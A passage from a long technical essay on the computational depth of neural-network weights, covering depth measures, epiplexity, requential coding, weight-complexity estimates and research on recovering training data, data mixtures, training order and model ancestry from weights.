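In the formula, each hidden unit adds cos(2πfm/p + a) and cos(2πfn/p + b) and squares the sum. Twice the product of two cosines is the cosine of the sum of their angles plus the cosine of the difference, so the square contains the term cos(2πf(m + n)/p + a + b). For each possible answer r, the network multiplies the square by cos(2πfr/p + a + b) and adds the results over the hidden units. If the units have different frequencies f and random shifts a and b, the products reinforce one another when r is the correct remainder and mostly cancel when it isn't. Computing each weight takes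 one cosine. Ordinary training produces weights of the same periodic form, but only after many updates.

Nobody has such a formula for chess or English, but training methods for games and language have become much faster. David Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported a 50-fold reduction in computation over comparable programs. In a public contest that Keller Jordan started in 2024, programmers cut the time to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy from 45 minutes to under three, on the same kind of eight-processor machine. Using the length of the original run to measure the depth of that ability would have overestimated it by a factor of at least 15.

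*Distillation*, which trains a smaller network on the outputs of a larger one, is a weaker kind of shortcut. It can take much less computation than training from scratch, but only for someone who already has the larger network. Otherwise, the computation used to train the larger network counts too.

### The file and the function

None of these shortcuts reproduces the original file. Gromov's formula gives weights that work, but not the exact weights of any trained network. With p = 97 and 500 hidden units, the network has 145,500 weights. Suppose the formula, with its frequencies and shifts fitted to a trained network, correctly predicts the first eight of each weight's 32 bits. A fast program for the exact file would still have to contain the other 24 bits of every weight, about 3.5 million bits in all. A program that repeats the training might need only a hundred thousand bits. If there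 is no better fast program, the file has a computational depth of more than three million bits, nearly all of it due to bits that hardly affect the network's answers.

Sunehag avoids this problem with a definition of depth that allows many acceptable outputs. It starts from a task and a required level of performance. Let C be the length of the shortest program, on a fixed reference computer, whose output reaches that level. Depth is the least work a given system needs to reach that level with instructions at most C + s symbols long. If only one output is acceptable and the system is the reference computer with nothing stored in advance, this is the version of logical depth that allows programs up to s bits longer than the shortest. If any network that plays chess well enough is acceptable, the low-order digits of its weights no longer matter.

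*Acquisition depth* applies this definition to obtaining a capability. A list of tests defines the capability, with a required performance and a work limit for each, and any state of the system that passes them all is accepted. Sunehag treats the data as given when comparing training methods. C is then very small, because a fixed program could try every possible file of weights and return the first that passes. For a network of Olmo's size, this might mean trying 2^(512 billion) files, but C measures only the program's length. Acquisition depth is therefore, in effect, the least work a training system needs to produce a passing network from short instructions.

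The result depends on the starting point. Adapting a network that has already learned English may take far less work than starting from random weights. Sunehag calls stored results that reduce later work *work-reducing information*. A chess endgame table is an example. Building it may take years of processor time, but a program that has it only needs to look up a position.

Any successful training run with short enough instructions sets an upper limit on acquisition depth, and each faster recipe lowers that limit. A lower limit would have to hold for every possible successful run. Acquisition depth also depends heavily on the choice of tests. A 20,000-bit table can store the answers to a fixed list of 10,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The acquisition depth of passing that test may therefore be tiny, even if the general knowledge it is meant to measure takes a great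 deal of work to acquire.

### Seeds, low-order digits and hardware noise

The weights of an untrained network look random, but a generator can reproduce them almost instantly from a 64-bit seed, so they are shallow. They would also be shallow if they were truly random.

True randomness during training would not make the weights' depth much greater than the length of the run, because the slow growth law also applies to random processes. Bennett's abstract for the 1988 paper, which appears in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), describes depth as the time it takes to generate an object from an algorithmically random input. AlphaZero starts from random weights and adds noise to its searches, but the length of its training run is still an upper limit on the depth of its final weights with high probability.

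The low-order digits of the weights are good candidates for depth, even though they are useless. In an exactly repeatable run, the code, the data and the seed determine these digits. But small rounding differences grow as training continues, so the only known way to get the last digits right is to repeat every step.

Hardware noise has the opposite effect. Processors that add the same numbers in a different order may round the total differently, and the order can vary from run to run unless engineers hold it constant. When it varies, a complete description of the weights must include the resulting rounding differences. The low-order digits become ordinary noise, which raises K^t(w) and K(w) alike and so adds no depth.

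A small amount of noise makes little difference. A program can correct one rounding by giving its position among the 10^24 operations, which takes about 80 bits. Olmo's run could have needed about 6.4 billion such corrections, or nearly 10,000 per update, before the list of them became longer than the file of weights. If the run needed appreciably fewer, and the text does not count towards the program's length, the recipe and the list together are still shorter than the print program, and an engineer who has the text and the list could replay the run.

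AlphaZero's games were another source of accidents, because 5,000 processors played at once while the network kept changing. Recording which processor finished each successive game takes up to 12.3 bits per game, or about 540 million bits for 44 million games. The weights fill only 750 million bits. The shortest description of the weights from the actual run may therefore be much longer than that of weights from a repeatable version of the run, which would give the actual weights correspondingly fewer bits of depth.

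### Counting only sequential steps

The totals so far include every operation, even when thousands of processors work at the same time. Machta's *Complexity, parallel computation and statistical physics* counts parallel steps instead. *Parallel depth* is the number of steps the fastest method needs on an ideal computer whose processors communicate without delay. The number of processors may grow as any fixed power of the system's size.

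Machta compares the Sun with the Earth's biosphere. The Sun's hot gas retains almost no trace of its past, so simulating a million years should be enough to produce a typical state. The biosphere preserves accidents from early life, so a simulation would have to cover about a billion years. Multiplying these times by mass gives a crude estimate of the total work, which is ten million times greater for the Sun. But if every part has its own processor, only the time matters, and the biosphere is a thousand times deeper. The parallel depth of a system made of independent parts is the depth of its deepest part.

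In training, all the tokens in a batch can pass through the network together, but each update must wait for the previous one. Olmo's 32-billion-weight model processed about 8.4 million tokens per update and made about 656,000 updates in its main stage. Each update involves a forward and a backward pass through 64 layers, for about 84 million sequential passes through a layer. Olmo's seven-billion-weight model has only 32 layers, but it used smaller batches and made 1.4 million updates, for about 90 million sequential passes. This upper limit on parallel depth is therefore slightly lower for the larger model, even though its training took about four times as much computation.

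AlphaZero's training run was longer still by this measure. Each of the 5,000 processors played about 8,800 games in succession. A game had about 90 moves, each move took 800 simulations, and each simulation passed through about 40 layers. If the simulations ran one after another, the run took about 25 billion sequential steps. That is 300 times as many as for Olmo, although AlphaZero used only about a hundredth of the total computation. These figures are upper limits, because another method might reach the same result in fewer sequential steps.

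The depth of a network's weights is separate from the number of sequential steps it takes to run the network, which can be very small even if the weights took billions of steps to find. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines a network's depth as the smallest depth of any circuit that computes the same function and has size at most polynomial in the number of weights.

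Parallel depth also differs from logical depth in being a property of a probability distribution rather than of a single file. An algorithm is given random numbers and has to produce a typical network of the kind that a training method yields. It doesn't have to reproduce the network from a particular seed, so the exact low-order digits of one run no longer matter. This also allows new shortcuts. For modular addition, one could draw random shifts and apply Gromov's formula, which should give something close to a typical trained network without any training.

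A similar possibility arises in diffusion-limited aggregation, a model of growth in which particles wander at random until they stick to a cluster. *Natural Complexity, Computational Complexity and Depth* (2011) explains that turning a given list of random numbers into the resulting cluster is P-complete, so the problem almost certainly has no very fast parallel solution. The clusters could still have little parallel depth, because some other procedure might produce clusters with the same statistics much faster. No existing theory can rule this out. Proving that Olmo's 656,000 updates had to happen in sequence would require ruling out every other way of producing a network like it.

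## What have attempts to measure depth and structure in weights found?

No algorithm computes the depth of a file of weights, so researchers have measured related quantities that a computer can estimate. The earliest attempt, *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity* (Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel, 2010), used pictures. It started from Bennett's first draft definition of an object's depth as the running time of its shortest program. It then replaced the shortest program with a compressed image file, and the running time with the time taken to decompress that file.

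They compressed 56 black-and-white images, each 600 by 600 pixels, as tightly as they could in the PNG format and averaged each image's decompression time over at least 30 runs. The images fell into eight groups with clearly different times. Microprocessors, faces, cities, engines and fractals took the longest, while random-looking images were among the fastest, close to images of a single colour. When the images were ranked by compressed size instead, the random-looking ones came near the top, and the two rankings were not significantly correlated. Decompression time therefore shares the most distinctive property of depth, which is that both noise and trivial patterns score low.

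It is weak evidence of anything more. The decompression time is an upper limit on logical depth, not a lower bound as Zenil and colleagues call it, because the compressed file and decoder are just one program for the image, and another of similar length might be faster. The times also hardly vary, because a PNG decoder does little more than copy earlier stretches of data, look up codes and predict pixels from their neighbours. The slowest image took only 2.46 times as long as the fastest, while the plausible histories of a microprocessor and a blank square surely differ in length by a far larger factor. A picture of the binary digits of pi would rank with the noise, since no PNG compressor would find the program that computes them. Zenil and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the compressor. They suggest checking whether a few extra bits in the file would shorten the decompression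 time, as Bennett's later definitions require.

### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues use neural networks to estimate how much structure an observer with limited time can learn from data. A network can learn patterns that nobody listed in advance, whereas a PNG compressor detects patterns from a fixed list.

Let X be a random source of n-bit strings, such as datasets drawn from the web. A model P is a program that can do two things within T steps: produce samples, and calculate the probability P(x) that it gives to any string x. Someone who uses the model to send the data needs |P| bits for the model itself and, on average, E[log 1/P(X)] bits for the data. Let P* be the model that makes the total as small as possible. Then the *epiplexity* S_T and the time-bounded entropy H_T are

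S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)].

For n coin tosses, the best model is a few lines of code that give every string the same probability, so the epiplexity is close to zero and the entropy is n bits. For a source that always alternates 0 and 1, both are small.

The definition of epiplexity resembles Koppel's sophistication, which also divides a description into structure and data. Finzi and colleagues show that simply replacing K with K^t in Koppel's definition to add a time limit would give every string about the same tiny sophistication. The structural part could always be a short interpreter that runs any program for t steps and then stops, which leaves the entire description of the string in the data. Such an interpreter can't serve as the model in epiplexity because, to calculate the probability of a string, it would have to try all the programs that might print it, and it would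 run out of time.

Pseudorandom data has almost no epiplexity. Suppose a generator expands k random bits into n bits, and no polynomial-time test can tell the output from coin tosses with an advantage greater than ε(k). For polynomial time limits, Finzi and colleagues prove that

S(output) ≤ c + n·ε(k)

for some constant c. The proof starts from the fact that a model can give a probability of 2^(−(n−j)) or more to at most 2^(n−j) strings, so coin tosses produce one of these strings with a chance of at most 2^(−j). If the generator produced them appreciably more often, the model would be a test that broke the generator. Every fast model therefore needs nearly n bits, on average, to encode the output. The total can't be more than about n bits either, because the coin-toss model achieves that, so almost nothing is left for the length of the model.

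Theorists have proved less about sources with high epiplexity. If one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, but log n is only about 43 for a terabyte of data. The evidence for large amounts of learnable structure comes from experiments.

One of these experiments used three cellular automata whose rules are equally short. Each example began with a random row of 64 cells, and the network had to predict the row after 48 steps. The dataset had 100 million tokens. Under rule 15, which produces a simple periodic pattern, the networks soon predicted the final row perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was maximal and there was no epiplexity. Under rule 54, whose patterns move and collide in partly predictable ways, they kept improving slowly, and epiplexity was high.

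Depth would not separate the three rules in this way. Given the starting row, a short program can produce the final row under any of them in 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates. Rule 15 has a shortcut, so its final rows are shallower than that. Rule 30 has no known shortcut, so its final rows are the best candidates for a depth of the full 3,072 updates, yet they have no measurable epiplexity. The lists of nonces from the hash puzzles are a more extreme case. If many people run the chain from different random first blocks, their lists look random to an observer without time to search for nonces, and have almost no epiplexity for that observer, although each list is evidence of 52 billion hashes.

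Epiplexity measures the length of the best model of a source, whereas depth measures the work needed to produce one particular object. Epiplexity can also fall when the observer gets more time. In a further experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that wrote out the intermediate rows first. At small compute budgets, direct prediction worked better, and the measured epiplexity rose as these networks learned more about the moving patterns, which they used in place of computation that exceeded their budget. Beyond a certain budget, the networks that wrote out the intermediate rows worked better and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because they had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

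### Describing a network by its training

Measuring epiplexity requires the length of the shortest good model, and the size of a weights file can greatly overestimate it. A network with a billion weights that has trained on a handful of examples has learned very little, but its file is as large as it would be after full training.

*Prequential coding*, the scheme behind the estimate for Olmo's training text, describes a network through its training data. A sender and a receiver train identical networks batch by batch. The message's length is the sum of the network's losses on all the batches, each measured before the network trains on that batch. The receiver ends up with the trained network as well as the data, so the message is a valid description of the weights. But it also encodes every unpredictable word in the text, whether or not the network learned anything from it.

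Finzi and colleagues sometimes subtract the bits that the final network would need to encode the same data. This leaves the area between the loss curve and the final loss, which anyone with the loss curve can estimate. They point out that the result is only a rough guide. It is the difference between two upper limits, which is not itself an upper limit. It also relies on symmetry of information, which can fail under a time limit. Even if a program of the estimated length exists, it might take much longer to run than the training did.

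Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a way to avoid using bits to encode the unpredictable words. Their method encodes a *student* network that trains on text it generates itself, guided by a *teacher* network that trains on real data. The encoder and decoder first agree on the student's starting weights, the training procedure and a random seed. At each step, the student uses the seed to generate a numbered series of candidate batches. The encoder compares the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each candidate and accepts one by a random rule, designed so that the accepted batch is distributed as if the teacher had written it. The encoder records only that batch's number and trains the student on the batch.

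The decoder reads the number, uses its own copy of the student to regenerate that candidate from the seed, and makes the same update. This requires neither the teacher nor any real data. The decoder's student is then identical to the encoder's, so the decoder can go on to the next number. After the last step, it has the finished weights.

The numbers are short when the two networks nearly agree. If they agree completely, the first candidate will do. If the teacher favours a certain kind of batch 1,000 times as strongly as the student does, the encoder may have to go through about 1,000 candidates to find one, and writing down its number takes about ten bits. In general, a message takes about as many bits as the *KL divergence* of the teacher Q from the student P,

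KL(Q‖P) = the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over batches x written by the teacher.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the average message is at most KL + 2 log(1 + KL) + 5.21 bits long. With batches of half a million tokens, the last two terms hardly matter.

The student and the teacher start from the same weights, so the divergence is zero at first. To keep it low, Qiu and colleagues average the teacher's weights over recent steps, so that the student doesn't have to follow every random fluctuation. From time to time they also reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it on real data, with the student paused, until it predicts text as well as the old teacher did. The new teacher usually diverges less from the student than the old one did.

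Producing such a code would take far too long, because the encoder has to generate about 2^KL candidates for each batch. A run on two billion tokens has about 3,800 batches. If the whole code were 0.2 gigabits long, each message would average about 52,000 bits, and the encoder would need about 2^52,000 candidates per batch. Smaller batches would make encoding faster but the code longer. Qiu and colleagues therefore calculated the lengths without producing any codes. They trained each student on batches taken directly from the teacher, which gives a student with the same statistics as one trained on decoded batches, and added up the divergences. They also proved that the real length would be close to this sum, within about one percent for a typical run. The result is good evidence that students like these have short descriptions, although nobody has produced such a description for any of them.

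### Shorter codes for larger networks

The main comparison used networks with 100 million weights, each trained on two billion tokens of small greyscale images, web text split into characters, or web text split into ordinary tokens. The requential code was one to two orders of magnitude shorter per token than the prequential code. Its total length stayed below 0.4 gigabits, or four bits per weight, and was well below that for the character text and the images. The prequential code was longer than the 32-bit weight file it was supposed to compress.

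For language models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a given amount of computation, the requential code takes close to one bit per weight. Encoding the training text for such a model at 2.5 bits per token would take 50 bits per weight. This partly addresses the problem with Olmo 3, where the only known way to repeat the training required a text much longer than the weights. Such a student has a description that is far shorter than its weights and doesn't contain the text.

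Qiu and colleagues took the smallest network's final loss on each dataset as a target, and found that the code needed to reach it got shorter as the number of weights grew about a hundredfold. Groups of up to eight networks that averaged their predictions also had shorter codes than a single network with the same loss.

A larger network takes more computation to decode for each token, and Qiu and colleagues attribute part of its advantage to that extra computation, so we can't conclude that larger networks are just simpler. Qiu and colleagues think smaller networks might also have shorter codes if a larger network helped to encode their training data.

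### One student, described in two ways

Consider a student with 100 million weights that trains on two billion tokens. As a 32-bit file, its weights take up 3.2 gigabits, or 400 megabytes. A program that contains the file can print it in well under a second. The requential code for such a student, trained on the character text or the images, is shorter than 0.4 gigabits, or 50 megabytes. Decoding it means repeating the student's training, at about six operations per weight for each token:

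6 × 10^8 × 2 × 10^9 = 1.2 × 10^18 operations.

A processor that performs 10^14 operations a second would need more than three hours. The short description is less than an eighth as long as the file, but needs about 375 million operations to produce each bit of the weights.

If the weights were deep, we would expect this pattern of a long, fast program and a short, slow one. Given these two programs, K^t(w) is at most 3.2 gigabits when t is just long enough to copy the file, and at most about 0.4 gigabits when t is long enough to repeat the training. The second bound assumes that the arithmetic repeats exactly and ignores the length of the short training program. If K^t(w) really were near 3.2 gigabits at the shorter time limit, the student's computational depth there would be at least 2.8 gigabits.

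But both figures are upper limits. A lower limit on depth requires a proof that K^t(w) is high when t is small, and experiments that only find short programs can't provide one. Someone might still find a 0.4-gigabit program that prints the same weights in a minute, which would make the student shallow at any time limit longer than that. The slow program may also be longer than necessary, because the code still uses bits to encode things that the student learned early and later forgot. Shortening it would make the student deeper.

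Most of the apparent gap also comes from digits that barely affect the network's predictions. Engineers can round a trained network's weights to about four bits each with only a small loss of accuracy, and unpacking the rounded file is fast. For a student with 100 million weights, the rounded file takes 0.4 gigabits. If the requential code takes one bit per weight, or 0.1 gigabits, the gap is 3.1 gigabits for the exact file but only about 0.3 gigabits for any network that predicts about as well. The evidence that a useful network needs a long computation is therefore about a tenth as large as the exact file suggests, though a gap of 0.3 gigabits would still be overwhelming evidence if someone could prove that no better fast program exists.

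The code reproduces every bit of the student's weights, but the student only approximates the teacher's predictions. The teacher is the network that was trained on real data in the usual way, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary file of weights has a short description. Recovering the teacher's exact weights would also require a list of corrections, which could be nearly as long as the original file.

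### Estimating complexity from the weights alone

A requential code requires a new training run, so we can't use it to study a finished file whose training nobody can repeat. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues instead estimate the complexity of weights directly. They clip the most extreme weights, round the rest to 256 evenly spaced levels and write each level as eight binary digits. The first digits of all the weights in a layer form one grid of 0s and 1s, the second digits form another, and so on. They cut each grid into blocks of 4 by 4 and look up every distinct block in a table.

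The table comes from running enormous numbers of very small programs and counting how often each block appears as the output. By the coding theorem, frequent outputs should have short descriptions. A block that occurs m times in a grid adds its value from the table once, plus log m bits. The final score is the total for the trained network divided by the total for random weights.

The score fell during learning and rose during overfitting in networks that classified pictures of clothing. In another experiment, a network learning addition modulo 97 fitted its training examples within a few passes through the data but took about 1,000 passes to get new examples right, a delay known as *grokking*. The score stayed high during the delay and fell once the network had learned the general rule. In Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, the score for the leading digits was nearly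 flat at first and fell after the loss had levelled off. Across 100 image networks, the leading digits showed the largest reduction, while the last digits looked random. This agrees with engineers' experience that a network can lose its last digits without much harm.

The timing of these changes is more convincing than their size. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues write that the complexity of their largest clothing classifier fell to about 5 percent of its initial value. But under their definition of the score, the values in their table give about 96 percent, a fall of 4 percent. The smaller fall is more plausible, because several of the eight grids hold low-order digits, which remain about as complex as random digits.

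The score depends heavily on how the method treats extreme weights. For the leading digits of the 100 image networks, the median was 89 percent with the usual clipping, 78 percent with less clipping and 35 percent with none. A few very large weights stretch the scale so that most of the others fall into a few neighbouring levels and share the same leading digit. A handful of outliers can therefore lower the score sharply, even if the rest of the network has no more structure than before.

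A large network can also contain nearly every block in the table, since only 65,536 different 4-by-4 blocks exist. A random grid of 2.4 million binary digits contains about 90 percent of them. Once a random grid contains them all, doubling its size adds only one bit per block to the method's total, or 65,536 bits. For a random grid of a billion digits, the Kolmogorov complexity would actually rise by a billion bits. The method can still rank networks by how regular their weights look at the scale of these blocks, but its totals are far from the networks' Kolmogorov complexity. The method also treats the eight grids as independent, so it would miss any pattern that links them.

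Even the direction of the change is misleading if we take the score as an estimate of K(w). The method gives untrained weights the highest possible complexity because they look random, but they come from a short seed, so their true complexity is already low and can barely fall. The requential code has a length of zero for those same weights and gets longer with every batch. A network's weights can therefore come to look more regular in small blocks while their shortest known description grows.

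## How much training history has been recovered from weights alone?

Researchers have worked out the rough mixture of topics in small training datasets and can tell very reliably whether one network descends from another. They have also recovered part of the order in which networks saw their training material, and some of the material itself. In almost every case they started with more than a single file of weights. Many of the experiments involve *fine-tuning*, in which an existing network (the *base model*) is trained further on a smaller dataset, and the researchers often have both the base model and the fine-tuned network.

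A successful recovery sets an upper limit on the work needed to find a fact, given what the investigator already had, but a failure shows only that one method failed with a given amount of work. For example, one method had full access to the internals of fine-tuned language models but gave only a vague description of what their training text was about. In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) later recovered passages of training text word for word without looking at the weights. They generated text while exaggerating the differences between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of its base model. The output included a fictional character accidentally introduced by the AI model that wrote the training data.

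Direct questions can also miss information that a network still holds. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that further training can restore some associations that a network no longer produces when asked.

### When the file is too small

Counting bits can sometimes prove that information is lost, whereas failing to recover it cannot. Olmo 3's training text compresses to almost 14 trillion bits, while the larger model's weights take up 512 billion bits. As with the pairs of coin tosses, the number of bits destroyed is at least the drop in complexity. If 14 trillion bits is close to the text's true complexity, training destroyed more than 96 percent of the text's information. Using the lower estimate of two trillion bits for the distinct text, the loss is still about three quarters.

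For fine-tuning, the same count is usually inconclusive. BERT, a language network that Google released in 2018, has about 110 million weights, or 3.5 billion bits at 32 bits each. A fine-tuning set of 5,000 short news items might compress to two million bits, so the weights could hold more than a thousand copies of it. If an investigator fails to recover the text, the count doesn't show whether training destroyed it or only made it hard to extract.

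### The mixture of topics

In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated what share of a fine-tuning dataset came from each of several domains. They used four collections of labelled text and treated each label as a domain. In the news collection AG News, for example, the domains were its four subject areas. For each collection, they generated 40 random mixtures of the domains, sampled 5,000 examples for each mixture, and fine-tuned the language models BERT and GPT-2 Small on each sample.

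The method blends the base weights and the fine-tuned weights in 15 different proportions to stand in for the checkpoints that an outsider doesn't have. For each blend, it calculates how far a training update on each of 2,500 labelled examples would move the weights towards those of the finished network. Updates on examples from domains that were common in the training data tend to move the weights further in that direction. A small second network converts the average movement for each domain into an estimate of that domain's share of the training data.

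The mean absolute error was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2 Small, or about five and ten percentage points. Guessing equal shares gives an error of 0.154. The best rival method, *membership inference*, judges separately whether each example was in the training data, and its errors were 0.063 and 0.141. But on a collection with ten domains, the best error for GPT-2 Small was 0.063, which was only slightly better than the 0.069 from guessing equal shares and slightly worse than membership inference.

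The shares of four domains are a very small part of the training history. By a rough calculation, knowing them to within about three percentage points provides fewer than ten bits of information, out of perhaps two million in the text.

The first estimate also took much more computation than the original training. The second network learned from 32 other fine-tuned models with known mixtures, each the best of five trial runs, which makes 160 runs of about the same size as the one under investigation. Later estimates can reuse these models, and the runs were small enough for a workstation graphics card. The investigator also needed the base model, a list of the possible domains and labelled examples from the same source. A version of the method without the extra training runs had an error of 0.086 on BERT, which is worse than membership inference.

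Huang and colleagues also tried the method with real checkpoints instead of the blends, and the errors rose to 0.074 and 0.121. They suggest that the real training path was too noisy. An ideal investigator could never do worse with the real checkpoints, because they could ignore those checkpoints and blend the endpoints instead. At least some of the error therefore comes from the method, not from missing information.

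The composition of the training data also leaves traces in much larger networks. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) trained a classifier to tell several web datasets apart, then applied it to text written by language models. The classifier could detect the source datasets, including for a model with seven billion weights trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that also estimates the proportions, by combining the mixture in a model's output with a formula for how the training mixture affects its losses. Even when most of the text itself is gone, the main obstacles to recovering its composition seem to be the computation required and the need to know the possible sources in advance.

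### Substitute training data

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for text that could replace an unknown fine-tuning set. Their method, SELECT, starts with the base weights, the final weights and a pool of public text. It calculates the training update that each passage would cause, and picks passages one at a time so that their updates add up to a step from the base weights towards the final ones. To reduce computation, it calculates updates for the last layer only and compresses each to 4,096 numbers.

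In one test, the hidden data were 10,000 AG News items, and the pool was 10,000 Wikipedia passages, which the fine-tuned network labelled by subject. A new network trained on 1,000 passages chosen by SELECT classified news with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 65 percent for random passages and 88 percent for the real data. On a harder task with 14 classes, accuracy was 60 percent with SELECT's passages, 40 percent with random passages and 88 percent with the real data.

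Morris and colleagues also measured *perplexity*, which is higher the worse a network predicts text. A three-billion-weight model from Meta's Llama family had a perplexity of 3.3 when trained on random passages, 2.3 when trained on selected ones and 2.0 when trained on the real data. For the one-billion-weight version, SELECT reached 2.61, but choosing the passages the network predicted best gave 2.63.

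The text that SELECT chose hardly resembled the real data. Its distance from the real data was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages and 0.685 for a sample of the real data itself, so it was about a tenth of the way from random text to real data. The most predictable passages were slightly closer than SELECT's, at 1.06, but a network trained on them reached only 63 percent accuracy. SELECT found a dataset with a similar effect, which is much easier than finding the one actually used.

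### Why averages survive when examples don't

Wynne (2025), in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, gives a simple case in which no method could recover the training data. If we fit a straight line to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1), we get y = x. The points (1, 1) and (2, 2) give the same line, so nobody can tell from the line alone which pair we used. Wynne argues that researchers tend to blame such failures on the reconstruction method when the cause may be the model itself.

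A model often depends on its data only through certain totals or averages, which statisticians call *sufficient statistics*. For example, if a model depends only on the sums of x and x² over a dataset, any two datasets of the same size with the same mean and spread produce the same model. An investigator might recover the mean and spread from that model, but never the individual numbers.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove a similar result for a kind of neural network. In 2022, Niv Haim and colleagues had reconstructed recognizable training images from the weights of small image classifiers. Their method relies on a theorem about networks that sort inputs into two classes. After long training, the weights θ of such a network approach, up to scale, a sum of contributions from its training points:

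θ = Σ λ_i · y_i · g(x_i).

Here y_i is +1 or −1 depending on the class of the point x_i, λ_i is a nonnegative coefficient, and g(x_i) is the change in the weights that would raise the network's output for x_i fastest. The method searches for points and coefficients that satisfy this equation.

Many other sets of points satisfy it too. In a two-layer network, g(x) changes linearly with x as long as the same units stay active. We can therefore replace a point x with two points on opposite sides of it, and divide λ between them so that their weighted average is still x, without changing the sum. If the real data lie in a lower-dimensional part of the space of possible inputs, as images with corners that are always black do, the new points can be as far from the real ones as we like.

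Refael and colleagues tested this with 500 random points on a sphere in 784 dimensions, starting the search at various distances from the centre. Every run satisfied the equation about equally well, with final scores between 330 and 332, but the reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved away from the sphere's true radius. They also trained networks on photographs after adding a constant to every pixel value. When the constant was 0.5, a search that didn't allow for it produced only vague likenesses of a few images, and when it was 5, the search failed completely. The earlier successes had depended on knowing the normal range of pixel values.

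Of these experiments, this one gives the best evidence that an obstacle is lost information, but the theorem is about the equation, not the exact weights. An investigator who knew the starting weights and the training procedure could retrain on each candidate dataset and compare the results. The false datasets might lead to different weights, and nobody has ruled this out.

### The order of the material

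Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned a one-billion-weight Llama model on facts about 16,000 famous people under made-up names. They divided the people into six groups and trained the model on one group after another. Afterwards they asked the model about each name and recorded its *activations*, the numbers its units produce while it processes a question. The average activations for the six groups lay along a line in the order of training. A simple classifier distinguished names in the first group from names in the last with more than 90 percent accuracy, even for names the classifier hadn't been trained on.

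After the network was trained for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The trace of individual training questions was much weaker. When each name appeared in two stages with different questions, classifiers identified the stage of a question only about 60 percent of the time, and after mixed training they could no longer identify it. That information may be gone, but these were simple linear classifiers, and a more complex one might still find a trace.

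The method took little computing, but the researchers already knew the stage of 80 percent of the names and used those names to train the classifier. A group's position on the line is also an ambiguous record of training order. When the researchers showed the network an old group again, that group's average moved to the "most recent" end. Training on one group for 15 passes instead of five moved its average in the same direction.

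An investigator can also guess some of the order in which a network learned its skills without examining the weights. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) found that models with 410 million to 13 billion weights acquire skills in much the same order, even when they train on different data. So recovering that order from a network would reveal little about its particular training run.

The order of documents in a shuffled dataset does differ from run to run. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that this order leaves a faint trace, because language models remember recent text slightly better than older text. They compared the probability a model assigns to each training passage with the passage's position in the training order. The correlation was usually between 0.001 and 0.1.

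If the two quantities are roughly normally distributed, even a correlation of 0.1 gives only about 0.007 bits of information about the position of one passage. Specifying a position among a million takes 20 bits, so nobody could reconstruct the order from these probabilities. But over 80,000 passages, the information adds up to more than 500 bits, which is overwhelming evidence for or against an order that someone already has. This experiment doesn't show whether the rest of the order is lost, because other features of the weights might contain more information about it.

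### Ancestry

Kuditipudi and colleagues used this trace to test whether one model descends from another. If a developer shuffled the training data at random, an unrelated model should show no correlation with the resulting order. The researchers tested more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from the Pythia and Olmo families. For all but six, the chance that an unrelated model would show such a strong correlation was at most about 10^(−8). In three of the weakest cases, fine-tuning had badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

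The tests used 100,000 tokens for Pythia models and five million for Olmo models. Running five million tokens through a model with seven billion weights takes about 7 × 10^16 operations, less than a millionth of the computation needed to train it on two trillion tokens. The order of an Olmo model's first pass through its data was still detectable after another 2.3 trillion tokens of training, though the test then needed 256 million tokens. The tester must have the training data in their original order. Using a second, unrelated model for comparison reduces the number of tokens needed about tenfold.

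This test also revealed an error in the documentation of one Pythia model, which lists its training data as the version of the dataset without duplicates. The model's probabilities match the order of the data in the version with duplicates, and the chance of such a match in an unrelated model is about 10^(−60).

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of ancestry that needs no training data. Each layer of a seven-billion-weight Llama 2 model has 11,008 interchangeable units. Rearranging them, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, and training doesn't favour any particular arrangement. Unit 17 in one network is therefore no more likely to resemble unit 17 than any other unit in a network that started from different random weights. The test pairs up the most similar units in two networks and checks whether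 the paired units have the same positions. If the networks are unrelated, the chance that every pair in a layer does is about 1 in 2^132,000.

A test that compared the weights of 21 models in all 210 pairs identified all 69 related pairs. One of the models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2. The test also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, is related to Llama 2. It did not flag as related two models that had trained on the same data from different starting weights.

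Rearranging the units defeats the basic test. A more robust version pairs the two models' units twice, using a different set of weights each time, and checks whether the pairings agree. Anyone rearranging the units would have to rearrange both sets of weights together, so the pairings would still agree. Zhu and colleagues used this version to trace the layers of two smaller Llama 3.2 models to the layers of Llama 3.1 from which Meta had made them. Neither version shows which of two related models came first, or whether both descend from a third.

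The arrangement of a network's units is a frozen accident in Bennett's sense. It adds almost nothing to the network's depth, but it is excellent evidence of descent because any other arrangement would have worked as well and later training is unlikely to change it. Information loss and the amount of computation needed both seem to be minor obstacles to establishing ancestry, as long as the investigator has a possibly related network to compare.

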